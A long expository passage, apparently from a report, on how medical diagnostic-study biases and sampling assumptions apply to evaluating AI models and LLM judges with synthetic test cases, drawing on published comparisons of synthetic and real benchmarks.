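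A *case-control study* is much cheaper. Researchers run the test on one group of people known to have the disease and another group without it, often healthy volunteers. The patients recruited this way tend to be seriously ill, which makes the disease easier to detect, and healthy volunteers rarely have anything that could trigger a false alarm. As a result, the measured sensitivity and specificity are both too high. This is a *spectrum effect*, meaning that accuracy depends on how obvious or doubtful the cases are.

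*Verification bias* arises when the test result influences who gets the reference standard. If the pharmacists read only the 585 conversations that the judge flagged, they will find 90 harmful answers and no missed ones, and the judge's sensitivity will appear to be 100%. Holtman and colleagues describe a remedy called a two-phase design, in which researchers check all the positives and a random sample of the negatives, then weight the sample to represent all the negatives. With a 10% sample of the 9,415 passed conversations, the pharmacists would find one missed harmful answer on average and count it as ten, which gives the correct sensitivity of 90%. But they might easily find none, two or three, and the estimate would then be 100%, 82% or 75%. The design saves labour but makes the estimate much less precise when the judge misses few failures.

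Rechecking only the cases where the judge and the pharmacists disagree can make the judge look better but never worse, because every existing agreement stays in place. Tai and colleagues ran a third test on their 86 disagreements, and it agreed with the new test in 55 of them. They reported this but left the main results unchanged.

An imperfect reference standard can make measured accuracy too low or too high. Suppose the pharmacists catch all 100 harmful answers but also wrongly label 198 of the good ones (2%) as harmful. A perfect judge would flag only the 100, so its sensitivity would appear to be 34% (100 of 298). If the pharmacists and the judge overlook the same plausible-sounding errors, they will agree on those answers and the judge's sensitivity will look too high.

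### How much case-control recruitment inflates accuracy

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, gathered 184 studies containing 218 evaluations of medical tests, and used a regression model to estimate what difference each flaw in the design made. They measured accuracy by the *diagnostic odds ratio*, which combines a sensitivity S and a specificity C into one number:

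[S / (1 − S)] × [C / (1 − C)].

A test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 9 × 19, or 171. Lijmer and colleagues found that evaluations with a separate control group (case-control studies) produced odds ratios 3.0 times as high as those that used ordinary patients (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). If the odds ratio is inflated threefold, a test that looks 90% sensitive and 95% specific in a case-control study might actually be about 84% sensitive and 92% specific. At 1% prevalence, its positive predictive value would be under 10% instead of 15%. Lijmer and colleagues also found that using different reference standards for positive and negative results inflated the odds ratio by a factor of 2.2.

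Holtman and colleagues put the average inflation from case-control recruitment at a factor of about five, but that figure is very uncertain. A further 487 studies give a ratio of 4.9 for comparisons of severe cases with healthy controls, but only five of them used that design, and the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 37. Those five studies covered two tests. The inflation was severe for a blood test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about drinking.

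For one type of chikungunya antibody test, *Diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for the diagnosis of Chikungunya virus infection* reports an average sensitivity of 93.1% and a specificity of 99.3% in case-control studies, compared with 83.2% and 96.1% in other studies. The two groups of studies evaluated different sets of kits, so study design may not explain the whole difference. For COVID-19 rapid tests, the World Health Organization asked for at least 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity. *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort* (Bibiza‐Freiwald, Vach and Zapf, 2025) reports that 79% of the tests examined in Germany met this standard in case-control studies, which mainly compared people with severe symptoms with people who had given blood before the pandemic. In later studies of ordinary patients, average sensitivity was 73% for people with symptoms and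 55% for people without.

The inflation doesn't always appear. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (2026) pooled nine studies, then removed the four with obvious control groups, and the accuracy hardly changed. But with only five studies left, the interval for sensitivity ran from 59% to 92%, so a good deal of inflation could have gone undetected.

The bias in case-control studies of diagnostic accuracy comes from taking the cases and controls from different places, not from choosing people by disease status. In a *nested* case-control study, researchers take both groups from a single set of patients whom doctors suspected of having the disease. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* drew many such samples from a full study of patients with suspected blood clots, and on average the samples gave nearly the same accuracy as the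 full study.

### Synthetic cases as cases and controls

Testing a judge on synthetic conversations closely resembles a case-control study that draws its cases and controls from separate sources. The evaluator might have a generator write 500 harmful answers and 500 good ones, which sets the prevalence at 50%. The generator is also told which kind to write. A model asked for a harmful answer about paracetamol will probably recommend a dose that is plainly too high. A real assistant's harmful answer is more likely to be mostly right, for example giving the correct adult dose to a user who mentioned a child's weight four messages earlier. Synthetic good answers may be blandly correct, while real ones include odd answers that look alarming but are not harmful.

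The same is true of the 3,000 conversations that test the assistant itself. The company decided how many of its 150 scenarios would concern children or overdoses. A model wrote the users' questions and presumably included the relevant facts, which real users may leave out.

Synthetic cases may make a system look either better or worse than it is. Holtman and colleagues note that specificity can come out too low when the controls are patients with a similar-looking disease instead of healthy people. The same may happen when an evaluator tells the generator to write borderline cases.

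Tai and colleagues used synthetic cases for four infections that were too rare to supply enough samples. Laboratory staff made 200 "contrived" specimens by adding cultured microbes to swabs from uninfected people. The test detected all 200, but Tai and colleagues reported this result separately and did not treat it as an estimate of how many infected patients the test would catch. Real infections vary in strain and concentration, and real specimens may contain substances that interfere with the test. The contrived specimens at each concentration came from one batch, so testing them amounted to testing a single preparation repeatedly. The company's 20 variations on each scenario have a similar weakness. The test's manufacturer funded the study, but the contrived specimens did not change the conclusion about any infection.

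Reweighting can correct for a difference between the mix of cases in the test set and the mix in real use. Suppose the judge flags 450 of the 500 harmful answers and 25 of the 500 good ones. Its sensitivity is then 90%, its specificity is 95%, and about 95% of its flags in the test set are correct. At a realistic prevalence of 1%, the formula for predictive value shows that only about 15% of its flags would be correct, provided that its sensitivity and specificity are the same on real conversations.

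Adjusting the prevalence does not correct for differences between synthetic and real cases within each class. Suppose the judge catches 95% of blatant errors and 45% of subtle ones, and nine in ten of the synthetic harmful answers are blatant. Its sensitivity on the test set is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45%, or 90%. If half of the harmful answers in real use are subtle, its sensitivity there is 70%, so it misses 30% of harmful answers instead of 10%. The evaluator could also reweight for subtlety, but only after learning from real conversations how common subtle errors are. Reweighting won't help if the real errors are subtler than any the generator wrote.

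### Starting with a case-control stage and moving to real patients

Medical researchers still use case-control studies to rule out poor tests early. If a test can't tell very sick people from healthy ones, there is little point in trying it on doubtful cases. A test that passes this check normally goes on to a study of consecutive patients, sometimes years later. Sometimes researchers use a case-control study because they have no practical alternative. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, chose the design for a study of hearing tests at school entry because so few children had the condition being tested for.

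Bibiza‐Freiwald and colleagues propose a *seamless design* that combines the two studies. Researchers recruit consecutive patients from the start. After 20% to 30% of the planned number, they pause and add known cases from elsewhere, such as hospital records, until cases and non-cases are equal in number. If sensitivity or specificity falls below a preset boundary, they stop the study. Otherwise they continue recruiting, and at the end they analyse only the consecutive patients.

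In one of their hypothetical examples, the researchers want 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity, set the boundaries at 80% and 75%, and plan for 500 patients. Only ten of the first 100 patients have the disease, so the researchers add 80 more cases. With these included, sensitivity is 89% and specificity is 76%, and the study continues. The final figures, from consecutive patients alone, are 82% and 77%. The added cases were easier to detect than ordinary ones, so an early verdict of success would have been wrong. The design therefore allows researchers to stop early for failure but not for success.

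Both analyses include the first patients, and only studies with good early results reach the second one, so the final accuracy estimates are slightly too high. Bibiza‐Freiwald and colleagues simulated 7,776 scenarios to measure this bias. When the test's true accuracy was above the boundaries, the bias was typically at most 2.5% of the distance between the true value and 100%, or a quarter of a percentage point for a sensitivity of 90%. They recommend setting the boundaries at least ten percentage points below the expected values, which also keeps the risk of rejecting a good test low. Researchers who used the design to test a questionnaire for narrowing of the spinal canal stopped after 107 cases and 138 controls because the specificity was below the 68% boundary.

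The company could test its judge in this way. It has no real conversations yet, so it would first open the assistant to a limited group of users and have pharmacists read every answer before it goes out. Suppose it plans for 15,000 conversations and expects 1% of the answers to be harmful. After 3,000 conversations, it would have about 30 real harmful answers and could add 300 synthetic ones. If the judge caught fewer than 80% of the 330, the company would stop and fix the judge. Otherwise, it would continue to 15,000 conversations, drop the synthetic answers, and estimate the judge's sensitivity from about 150 real harmful answers, to within about five percentage points.

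At the pause, the company could also compare the judge's sensitivity on the 30 real harmful answers with its sensitivity on the 300 synthetic ones. With only 30 real cases, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the comparison would detect only a large difference.

The stopping rule relies on the added cases being no harder than real ones. Bibiza‐Freiwald and colleagues simulated added cases that were either as easy to detect as ordinary cases or ten points easier, a reasonable assumption for patients from hospital records. If the company's generator produces unusually subtle errors, a judge that would do well in real use could fail at the pause. Before rejecting the judge, the pharmacists should read the synthetic answers it missed and decide whether the assistant would ever produce similar ones.

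## Which sampling assumptions hold when a model generates the cases

Even with a perfect judge, the company would learn only how its assistant did on 3,000 model-written conversations, but it wants to make a claim about a million conversations with the public. Whether the test supports that claim depends on which population the 3,000 conversations represent, and evaluators don't agree on how to decide this even for ordinary benchmarks.

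### Three populations a score can describe

Suppose a model scores 90% on 400 questions. That score could describe its performance on just those 400 questions, on a wider population of similar questions, or on everything the generator could write.

NIST calls a score on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy". Once the questions are fixed, chance affects only the model's answers, so an evaluator can remove nearly all the uncertainty by asking each question many times. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. On a harder test of 400 questions with that spread, one answer per question gives a standard error of 2.0 points for those 400 questions and 2.5 points for the wider population of questions. Ten answers per question reduce these errors to 0.6 and 1.6 points.

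Benchmark accuracy requires no assumption about where the questions came from. It suits a company whose pharmacists have listed 200 pairs of drugs that nobody should combine, because the company's claim is only about those pairs. It also suits a developer who reruns old failures after every update. But most people who read a benchmark score are not interested in those particular questions.

Evaluators usually want what Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call generalized accuracy, which is in effect the score across Miller's super-population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not in generalized accuracy, because one of them may happen to be strong on the questions that were included. The weakness of this reading is that experts wrote the questions instead of drawing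 them at random from a population, and "similar" has no definition apart from the questions themselves. Medical statisticians make the same assumption about patients. *A roadmap to using randomization in clinical trials* describes the usual analysis of a trial as an "invoked population model", which treats the patients in the trial as an unbiased sample from an infinite population.

An evaluator who uses a generator doesn't have to posit a population of cases, because the generator can supply as many as needed. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for such tests. The evaluator writes a program that assembles prompts at random, for instance by taking a random path through a network of related harmful questions and asking them in that order. Each run of the program is separate, so the prompts are independent and a standard exact confidence interval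 is valid. In one test, Chaudhary and colleagues certified with high confidence that the vision-language model Qwen-VL responds safely in at most 10% of driving scenarios that involve a right turn in the rain.

A related tool, *BEAVER* (2025), computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt satisfies a rule. Chaudhary and colleagues combine the two, so only the choice of prompts is random.

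These certificates are precise, but only about a distribution that somebody chose. A bad result is useful by itself, since a driving model that mishandles nine in ten rainy right turns has a serious fault however often it rains. A good result shows only that the system copes with the scenarios in the program. The medicines company can't claim even that yet, because it did not draw its 3,000 conversations separately.

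### From the generator's output to the public

Tan and Zrnic (2026) write in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* that learning about the real world from synthetic data is "of course, impossible" without an assumption that relates the synthetic and real distributions.

For example, suppose 2% of the medicines assistant's users have lost the packet and describe a tablet by its colour and shape. The generator nearly always includes the drug's name, so only 0.1% of its conversations are like this. The assistant gives a harmful answer in 10% of these conversations and never fails on anything else. Its true failure rate is then 0.2%, twice what the company will tolerate, and 2,000 people a month get a harmful answer. On the generator's conversations, the failure rate is 0.01%.

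Suppose also that the 3,000 synthetic conversations are independent and the judge makes no mistakes. About three of them will describe a tablet, and the chance that the assistant never fails is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or 74%. With 3,000 random real conversations, only about one test in 400 would find no failures. The company could not tell from the synthetic transcripts whether it has this assistant or a safe one.

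### Random sampling and random allocation in trials

Clinical trials seldom start with a random sample of patients either. The people in a trial met its entry rules, lived within reach of a participating hospital and agreed to take part. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* calls them a convenience sample and notes that nobody can draw a random sample of future patients. *A literature review on the representativeness of randomized controlled trial samples* (Kennedy-Martin, Curtis and colleagues, 2015) covers 52 studies comparing trial patients with ordinary ones in cardiology, mental health and oncology. In 37 of these studies, the researchers concluded that the trial patients were unrepresentative or that the differences could limit how far the results applied. Ordinary patients were often older and had more illnesses.

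Doctors rely on trials anyway because of random allocation. Suppose eight patients enter a trial and a lottery gives four of them the new drug. All four recover and none of the others do. If the drug had no effect, the same four people would have recovered in either arm, and only 1 of the 70 equally likely allocations would have put them all in the drug arm. That gives a one-sided P value of 1.4%, which doesn't depend on where the patients came from. It is evidence that the drug worked in these eight people, but estimating its effect in anyone else requires a further assumption.

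A randomized trial gives better evidence about the difference between its arms than about the outcome in either arm. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* supports a kidney cancer trial's reported comparison between drug and placebo, but criticizes its confidence intervals for the share of each group alive without a recurrence after two years, because those shares depend on who happened to enrol. The difference can still apply to other patients if it is the same for them, even when their outcomes are worse in both arms.

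Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, explain that a treatment's average effect differs between the trial and the target population when the treatment works better for some kinds of people than others and the trial has a different mix of them. A drug that helps people under 70 and does nothing for anyone older will do better in a trial of mostly younger patients than in a clinic full of older ones.

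*Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis* (2019) gives two conditions for the difference to transfer. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, the treatment effect must be the same inside and outside the trial, and each kind of person in the target population must have had some chance of taking part. To transfer the outcome in each arm as well, researchers must assume that people with the same characteristics have the same average outcomes inside and outside the trial. Dahabreh and colleagues call this assumption strong and untestable.

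### When a ranking of two models transfers

Testing two models on every synthetic case is even better than randomly dividing the cases between them, because the two sets of cases are then identical. The comparison is valid for the mix of cases the generator produces. The difference between the models is sure to be the same size in real use only if it doesn't vary with the kinds of cases that the generator produces too often or too rarely.

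Suppose the company's new version is four percentage points more accurate than the old one when the patient is an adult, but eight points less accurate when the patient is a child. The patient is a child in 10% of the synthetic conversations and 40% of the real ones. The new version therefore leads by 2.8 points on the synthetic set (0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 8) but trails by 0.8 points in real use (0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 8).

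The ranking alone can survive some variation. If the new version halves the failure rate on every kind of question, it will win whatever the mix, although its lead will be five points where the old version fails 10% of the time and two points where it fails 4%. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, derives how much variation it takes to reverse a ranking when a test leaves out part of the target population. If W is the share left out, Δ₁ the difference between the models on the cases included and Δ₂ the difference on the rest, the overall difference is

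(1 − W)Δ₁ + WΔ₂.

When Δ₁ is positive, the ranking reverses if the lead is more than Δ₁/W smaller on the excluded cases than on the included ones. Suppose the new version leads by three points on the generated conversations, and the generator misses a fifth of the conversations that real users have. The lead would have to be more than 15 points smaller on the missing conversations, which means the new version would do over 12 points worse than the old one there. If the generator misses half of real conversations, the ranking reverses when the new version does more than three points worse on them. Both calculations assume that the generator produces the conversations it does cover in their real proportions.

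Benchmarks often leave out more than half of the population they were built from. Li audited ten widely used benchmarks and found that seven excluded between 20% and 99.97%. Li could test the effect on rankings for one of these, which asks models to complete missing links between word meanings in WordNet, a dictionary database. It omits 71,094 of 112,199 meanings, generally the rarer ones. When Li restored them as candidate answers and compared six models, only one of the 15 pairs of models clearly changed order, and that reversal disappeared under another common scoring measure. This is mildly reassuring about rankings, but it comes from a single benchmark, and the restored meanings only added wrong answer options to the existing questions.

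### How many real cases an unlimited synthetic set is worth

For the failure rate itself, even a small generator gap limits what a test can achieve. Suppose an assistant is right in 90% of real conversations and in 93% of everything the generator could write. The usual measure of an estimate's quality is its mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, which equals the variance plus the square of the bias. With n synthetic conversations, it is

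0.93 × 0.07 / n + 0.03².

The first term shrinks as n grows, but the second stays at 0.0009. A random sample of m real conversations has no bias, so its mean squared error is 0.90 × 0.10 / m, which equals 0.0009 when m is 100. Even an unlimited supply of synthetic conversations therefore gives an estimate no more accurate than one from 100 real conversations. If the gap were one point, the equivalent sample would be 900 real conversations.

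As with the rail chatbot, the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value as cases are added.

| Synthetic conversations | Real conversations worth the same | Chance that the 95% interval contains the true 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58 | 71% |
| 400 | 85 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 93 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 99 | practically zero |

With 10,000 conversations, the interval runs from about 92.5% to 93.5%, and the true value is about 12 standard errors from its centre. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) derives the same pattern for election polls. If the bias in who responds and the share of the population polled both stay fixed, the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the sample size.

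Bradley and colleagues report that a small online panel's intervals for vaccination contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the intervals from a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses a wave missed it almost every time.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, use this problem to measure how well models simulate survey respondents. They take questions that real people have already answered and define the number of people a model is worth as the largest number of simulated answers for which a slightly widened interval still contains the human result on nearly all the questions. In their illustration, 40% of real people give a certain answer but the model gives it 60% of the time, and the interval excludes the human result once there are about 18 simulated answers.

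Huang and colleagues recommend limiting the number of answers generated for a new question, so that the interval stays wide enough to allow for the bias. Tan and Zrnic instead recommend generating as many as possible and separately estimating the gap between generated and real answers. Their approach seems preferable because it can also shift the interval towards the truth. Both approaches require real answers to similar questions.

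An estimate that a set of synthetic cases is "worth 100 real cases" applies to only one purpose. *Big data, big problems* argues the same about surveys. If two versions of an assistant both score three points too high on synthetic conversations, the error cancels when they are compared, and 10,000 synthetic conversations may be worth thousands of real ones for that comparison.

### Limiting the gap without labelled real cases

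If the company knew the gap was at most three points, it could widen its interval by three points on each side, as Tan and Zrnic point out. The interval from 92.5% to 93.5% would become 89.5% to 96.5%, which contains the true value. But finding such a limit normally requires real results, either on the same task or, as in the method Tan and Zrnic propose, on similar past tasks.

One limit on how much failure rates can differ between real and synthetic conversations requires no labels. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of cases. The cases on which the assistant fails are one such set, so the two failure rates can't differ by more than this distance.

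For rare failures, the limit is nearly always too loose to use. Descriptions of tablets make up 2% of real conversations and 0.1% of synthetic ones, so the distance is at least 1.9 percentage points, and may be larger if the distributions differ in other ways. Even if the company knew that the assistant never fails on synthetic conversations, it could conclude only that the real failure rate is no higher than this distance, which is at least 19 times the tolerance. To support a claim of 1 in 1,000, the distance must be below 0.1 percentage points.

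That requirement is extremely demanding. Suppose someone has to guess whether a conversation is real or synthetic, and both are equally likely. If the distance is D, the best possible guesser is right with probability (1 + D)/2. At a distance of 0.1 points, nobody could be right more than 50.05% of the time. If a classifier is right 60% of the time, the distance is at least 20 points. A distance that large leaves the company without a useful limit on the difference in failure rates, but it doesn't show that the rates differ, because many of the differences the classifier detects may be harmless, such as better spelling in the synthetic conversations.

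### Reweighting to the real proportions

Weighting uses more specific information. The evaluator weights each synthetic case by the real share of its kind divided by the synthetic share. A conversation that describes a tablet would get a weight of 2%/0.1%, or 20, and every other conversation a weight of 0.98. Dahabreh and colleagues use similar weights to apply trial results to a wider group of patients, and they need only those patients' characteristics, not their outcomes. The company could likewise estimate the real shares from a pharmacy helpline's record of questions, without knowing how the assistant would have answered them.

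In this example, the weighted estimate is correct on average but useless in practice. In 74% of tests there are no failures, so the estimate is zero. A single failure makes it 20/3,000, or 0.67%, more than three times the true rate. Telling the generator to write 300 conversations about unidentified tablets would work much better. About 30 would fail, and multiplying that 10% failure rate by the 2% of real conversations that involve such tablets gives the correct 0.2%. Even 29 such conversations would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one failure. Being able to target cases like this is an advantage of synthetic testing, but someone at the company has to know that people describe tablets this way, and roughly how often.

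If the generator never produces some kind of conversation, the sample contains no conversations of that kind to weight. Li makes the same point about benchmarks whose rules exclude some cases with certainty.

Weighting also does not correct differences between synthetic and real cases of the same kind, as the judge's blatant and subtle errors showed. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, a paper about simulated consumers, Tigre and Souto (2026) call the wrong mix of people "wrong WHO" and unrealistic answers "wrong WHAT".

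Suppose that questions about children make up 20% of real conversations but only 10% of synthetic ones. The assistant fails on 8% of real questions about children and 2% of other real questions. The synthetic questions are easier, so the corresponding failure rates are 5% and 1%. The overall failure rate is therefore 1.4% on synthetic questions and 3.2% on real ones. Weighting the synthetic questions to match the real mix raises the estimate to 1.8%, which closes less than a quarter of the gap.

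After weighting, respondents to the Census Bureau's vaccination survey closely matched US adults in education, yet by May 2021 the survey overestimated vaccination by 14 percentage points. People who respond to a survey can differ from people with the same education who don't respond. Tigre and Souto simulated a case in which people's willingness to respond depended on the answer they would have given. Even with a more elaborate correction than simple weighting, the 95% intervals contained the true value in no more than 0.2% of runs.

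### Filtering for difficulty

Evaluators often discard easy cases because every model passes them. This saves effort, but the remaining cases represent a different population, which depends on the models used as the filter.

If a benchmark keeps only the tasks that fewer than half of a panel of eight models can solve, one model's result affects the selection only when exactly three of the other seven solve the task. The task is then kept if the model fails and removed if it succeeds, so including its result can never raise its own score on the remaining tasks. Li measured this effect with stored results from BigCodeBench, a set of coding tasks. Including a model's result in the selection lowered its score by about 4.1 points on a panel of eight and 0.4 points on a panel of 96. Panel members' scores also fell by 1.2 points on answers to differently worded prompts that were not used in the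 selection. When half of the panel came from one model family, scores fell by about 0.7 points for models from that family that were not on the panel.

MMLU-Pro used a panel of eight models, four of them from the Llama 2 family, to remove easy questions from MMLU. Li compared model rankings on all the original questions with rankings on those that survived. In all 36 clear reversals, the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama 2. (A later review also removed some questions, so the panel may not be responsible for all of this.) Of the other models, 35 scored at least 30% on the surviving questions, where guessing gives 25%. Only 7 of their 595 pairs changed order, no more than in random subsets. Filtering seems to do little harm to comparisons between capable models unrelated to the panel.

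The company could easily make a worse mistake. Suppose it generates 10,000 conversations and keeps only the 500 in which the old version left out a warning. Both versions fail 5% of the time, and their results differ on 4% of conversations. The new version will then fail on 300 of the 500 and appear to have fixed 40% of the old version's failures. The company has discarded the 200 conversations in which only the new version fails.

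Some methods adapt the cases to the model under test. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps generated items that at least one panel model passes between 20% and 80% of the time, and writes new items when a model falls outside the panel's range. This is a sensible way to place models on a common difficulty scale, but it can't show how often a model fails in use, because the number of items it fails depends mostly on how hard the method made them.

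### Revising the generator after seeing results

An evaluator who changes the generator's prompt also changes the population of cases being sampled. Suppose the evaluator tries five prompts, runs 400 conversations with each and reports the lowest failure rate. If the true rate is 5% for all five, the lowest result will average about 3.8% by chance. A fresh run with the chosen prompt removes that error. But if the prompts differ in difficulty, the fresh run will accurately measure the failure rate for one of the easier prompts.

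In safety testing, evaluators often keep asking for harder scenarios until the model fails. To estimate a failure rate afterwards, they have to keep the generator unchanged and draw new cases. They can save the cases that caused failures as a fixed test set for later versions of the model.

Removing unrealistic cases can also bias the result, even when each removal is justified. Suppose the assistant fails in 20 of 400 conversations, and a fifth of the conversations are unrealistic, among failures and successes alike. A developer who reads only the 20 failures and removes the four unrealistic ones will report 16 failures in 396 conversations, or 4%. Checking all 400 would have left 16 failures in 320, which is still 5%. Whoever judges realism should do so before anyone knows which conversations the assistant failed.

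## How far results on synthetic cases differ from results on real ones

To measure a generator gap, researchers have to run the same systems on synthetic and real cases, then compare the scores, the ranking of the systems or the failures. Synthetic and real results may match on one of these measures but not another. For example, a synthetic test may rank five chatbots correctly but give the wrong failure rate for each. It may also give about the right failure rate but produce different failures from those that occur on real cases.

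Most published comparisons of synthetic and real cases use exam-style questions or customer-service conversations, on which systems fail often, so they can't show how much the results would differ for a failure as rare as the 1 in 1,000 that the medicines company will tolerate.

### Generated exam questions

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to remake parts of two human-written reading tests. CondaQA questions are about what follows from a negated statement in a passage, and DROP questions require counting or arithmetic on facts in a passage. After several rounds of prompt revision, one of the researchers judged 73% of the generated CondaQA questions and 89% of the generated DROP questions valid. A panel of 16 language researchers accepted generated questions slightly more often than human-written ones (65% against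 58% for CondaQA, and 81% against 78% for DROP).

Gill and colleagues then gave five models valid questions of both kinds. The CondaQA scores below are percentages of correct answers. The DROP scores, out of 100, measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer.

| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
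| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model did better on the generated questions. This may be because the human writers added complications that the generator didn't. Their CondaQA questions averaged 27 words, against 18 for the generated ones. On DROP, the five models ranked in the same order on both sets, but on CondaQA, GPT-4o went from last to first. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't yet replace human-written ones, even for comparing models.

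The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The generated CondaQA set had only about 59 usable questions, so each score has a standard error of about five points. All five models scored within eight points of each other, so chance alone could have reordered them. In the DROP comparison, the human-written questions were unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on them but 83.1 on a larger sample of 1,000 questions from the original test, close to its 84.8 on the generated questions. Much of the apparent gap may come from which human-written questions the researchers used.

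Generated questions can also be harder than the originals. *YourBench* (2025) presents a tool that writes tests from documents, and uses it to remake seven MMLU subjects from Wikipedia pages. Eight models took both versions, and most scores were lower on the remade one. Across 56 combinations of model and subject, the correlation between the original and remade scores was only 0.38. When each model's scores were averaged over the seven subjects, the correlation rose to 0.96 and the models ranked in the same order on both versions. The paper treats the matching order as its main result.

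The two correlations differ so much because averaging removes the differences between subjects. Qwen1 72B's score in social science fell from 91% on the original questions, where it was the model's best subject, to 50% on the remade ones, where it was its worst. In virology, its score rose from 55% to 63%. The other models lost between 24 and 42 points in social science, and all but one gained in virology. Within a single subject, the remade questions still ranked the models well. The published scores give a correlation across the eight models of 0.99 for social science and 0.87 for virology.

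So the remade test ranked the models well but was a poor measure of any model's knowledge of a subject. The perfect match in the ranking was also partly luck, because the averages of Qwen1 72B and Qwen2.5 7B on the remade questions were only 0.24 points apart, and each had a standard error of about one point.

Results on synthetic questions depend heavily on which model generates them. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) had 13 models write questions about passages from 12 existing datasets, then compared the results with those from the human-written questions. For multiple-choice questions pooled from five generators, the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.74 for scores and 0.91 for model rankings. The ranking correlation fell to 0.61 when the tested models had to write their own answers.

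When one model generated all the questions, the correlation between multiple-choice scores on synthetic and human-written questions ranged from 0.82 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.28 for GPT-4.1 mini, whose questions were so easy that nearly every model got almost all of them right. Majurski and Matuszek suspect that some generators put so much detail into a question that it helps the model answer. An evaluator would notice if nearly every model scored close to 100%, but without human-written questions for comparison, it would be much harder to notice that GPT-4.1, at 0.58, was a worse generator than Llama 4 Maverick. These correlations may be too high, because a model had lightly rewritten the human questions so that they made sense without the passage.

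### Systems that search documents before answering

Exam questions differ from the questions people ask in real use. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) came closer to real use in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, because two of their four datasets contained questions that people had asked a software company's internal chatbots. These chatbots search a collection of documents and pass the best matches to a language model, which writes the answer. For each dataset, the researchers compared 94 to 100 human questions with 100 that GPT-4o had written from the documents.

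Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings. It is the share of pairs of systems in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. In one experiment, four systems used the same language model but differed in how many passages they retrieved and how closely a passage had to match the question. The average τ was between 0.67 and 0.84 on three common measures of answer quality. Four systems form six pairs, so a τ of 0.67 means that five pairs kept their order and one reversed.

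In the other experiment, the systems retrieved passages in the same way but used different language models to write the answers. The human and synthetic rankings were often only weakly correlated, and on some measures τ was negative. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest two reasons. The synthetic questions were more specific than the vague ones people ask, which may suit some models' style of answering better than others'. Questions written by GPT-4o may also favour GPT-4o, which was one of the models ranked. Each experiment had only four or five systems, so the researchers didn't test for significance.

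This fits the condition that a difference shouldn't depend on the kinds of cases the generator gets wrong if it is to transfer. The medicines company could therefore trust a synthetic comparison of two search settings for its assistant more than one of assistants built on different models.

The synthetic questions also didn't reveal the weakness of retrieving only one passage. On most of the human datasets, a system that did this was clearly worse at finding relevant material, because the top match often wasn't enough to answer the question. On the synthetic questions the top match usually was enough, so the same system looked fine. A generator that writes each question from a single document will tend to produce questions that a single document can answer.

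### Simulated customers

Two research groups have replaced a simulated user with people and kept the rest of the test the same. Both used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a language model plays a customer with a written goal, such as returning an order. The tested system, called the agent, talks to the customer and can change records in a shop's or airline's database. An automatic check then scores the agent's success, mainly from the final state of the database.

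Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and ran the same tasks with 31 user simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one.

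The simulators were easier for the agent to deal with than human users were. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its turns were short, compared with 29% for people. Simulators also tended to supply names and order numbers without being asked, and rarely showed anger. The agent succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate users or behave like people than it did with human users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the four models' trouble following the task instructions, not to greater realism.

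Some of the simulators came fairly close to people on outcomes. The gap in success rates, averaged across levels of task difficulty, was 10 points between GPT-4o and people and 17 points between GPT-5.1 and people. Separate groups of people differed from each other by 8 points on the same measure. Each task had three human conversations, so a good part of all these gaps is probably noise.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent fixed and changed only the model playing the customer. Across 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who upgraded the simulator between two tests could easily mistake the difference for a nine-point improvement in the agent.

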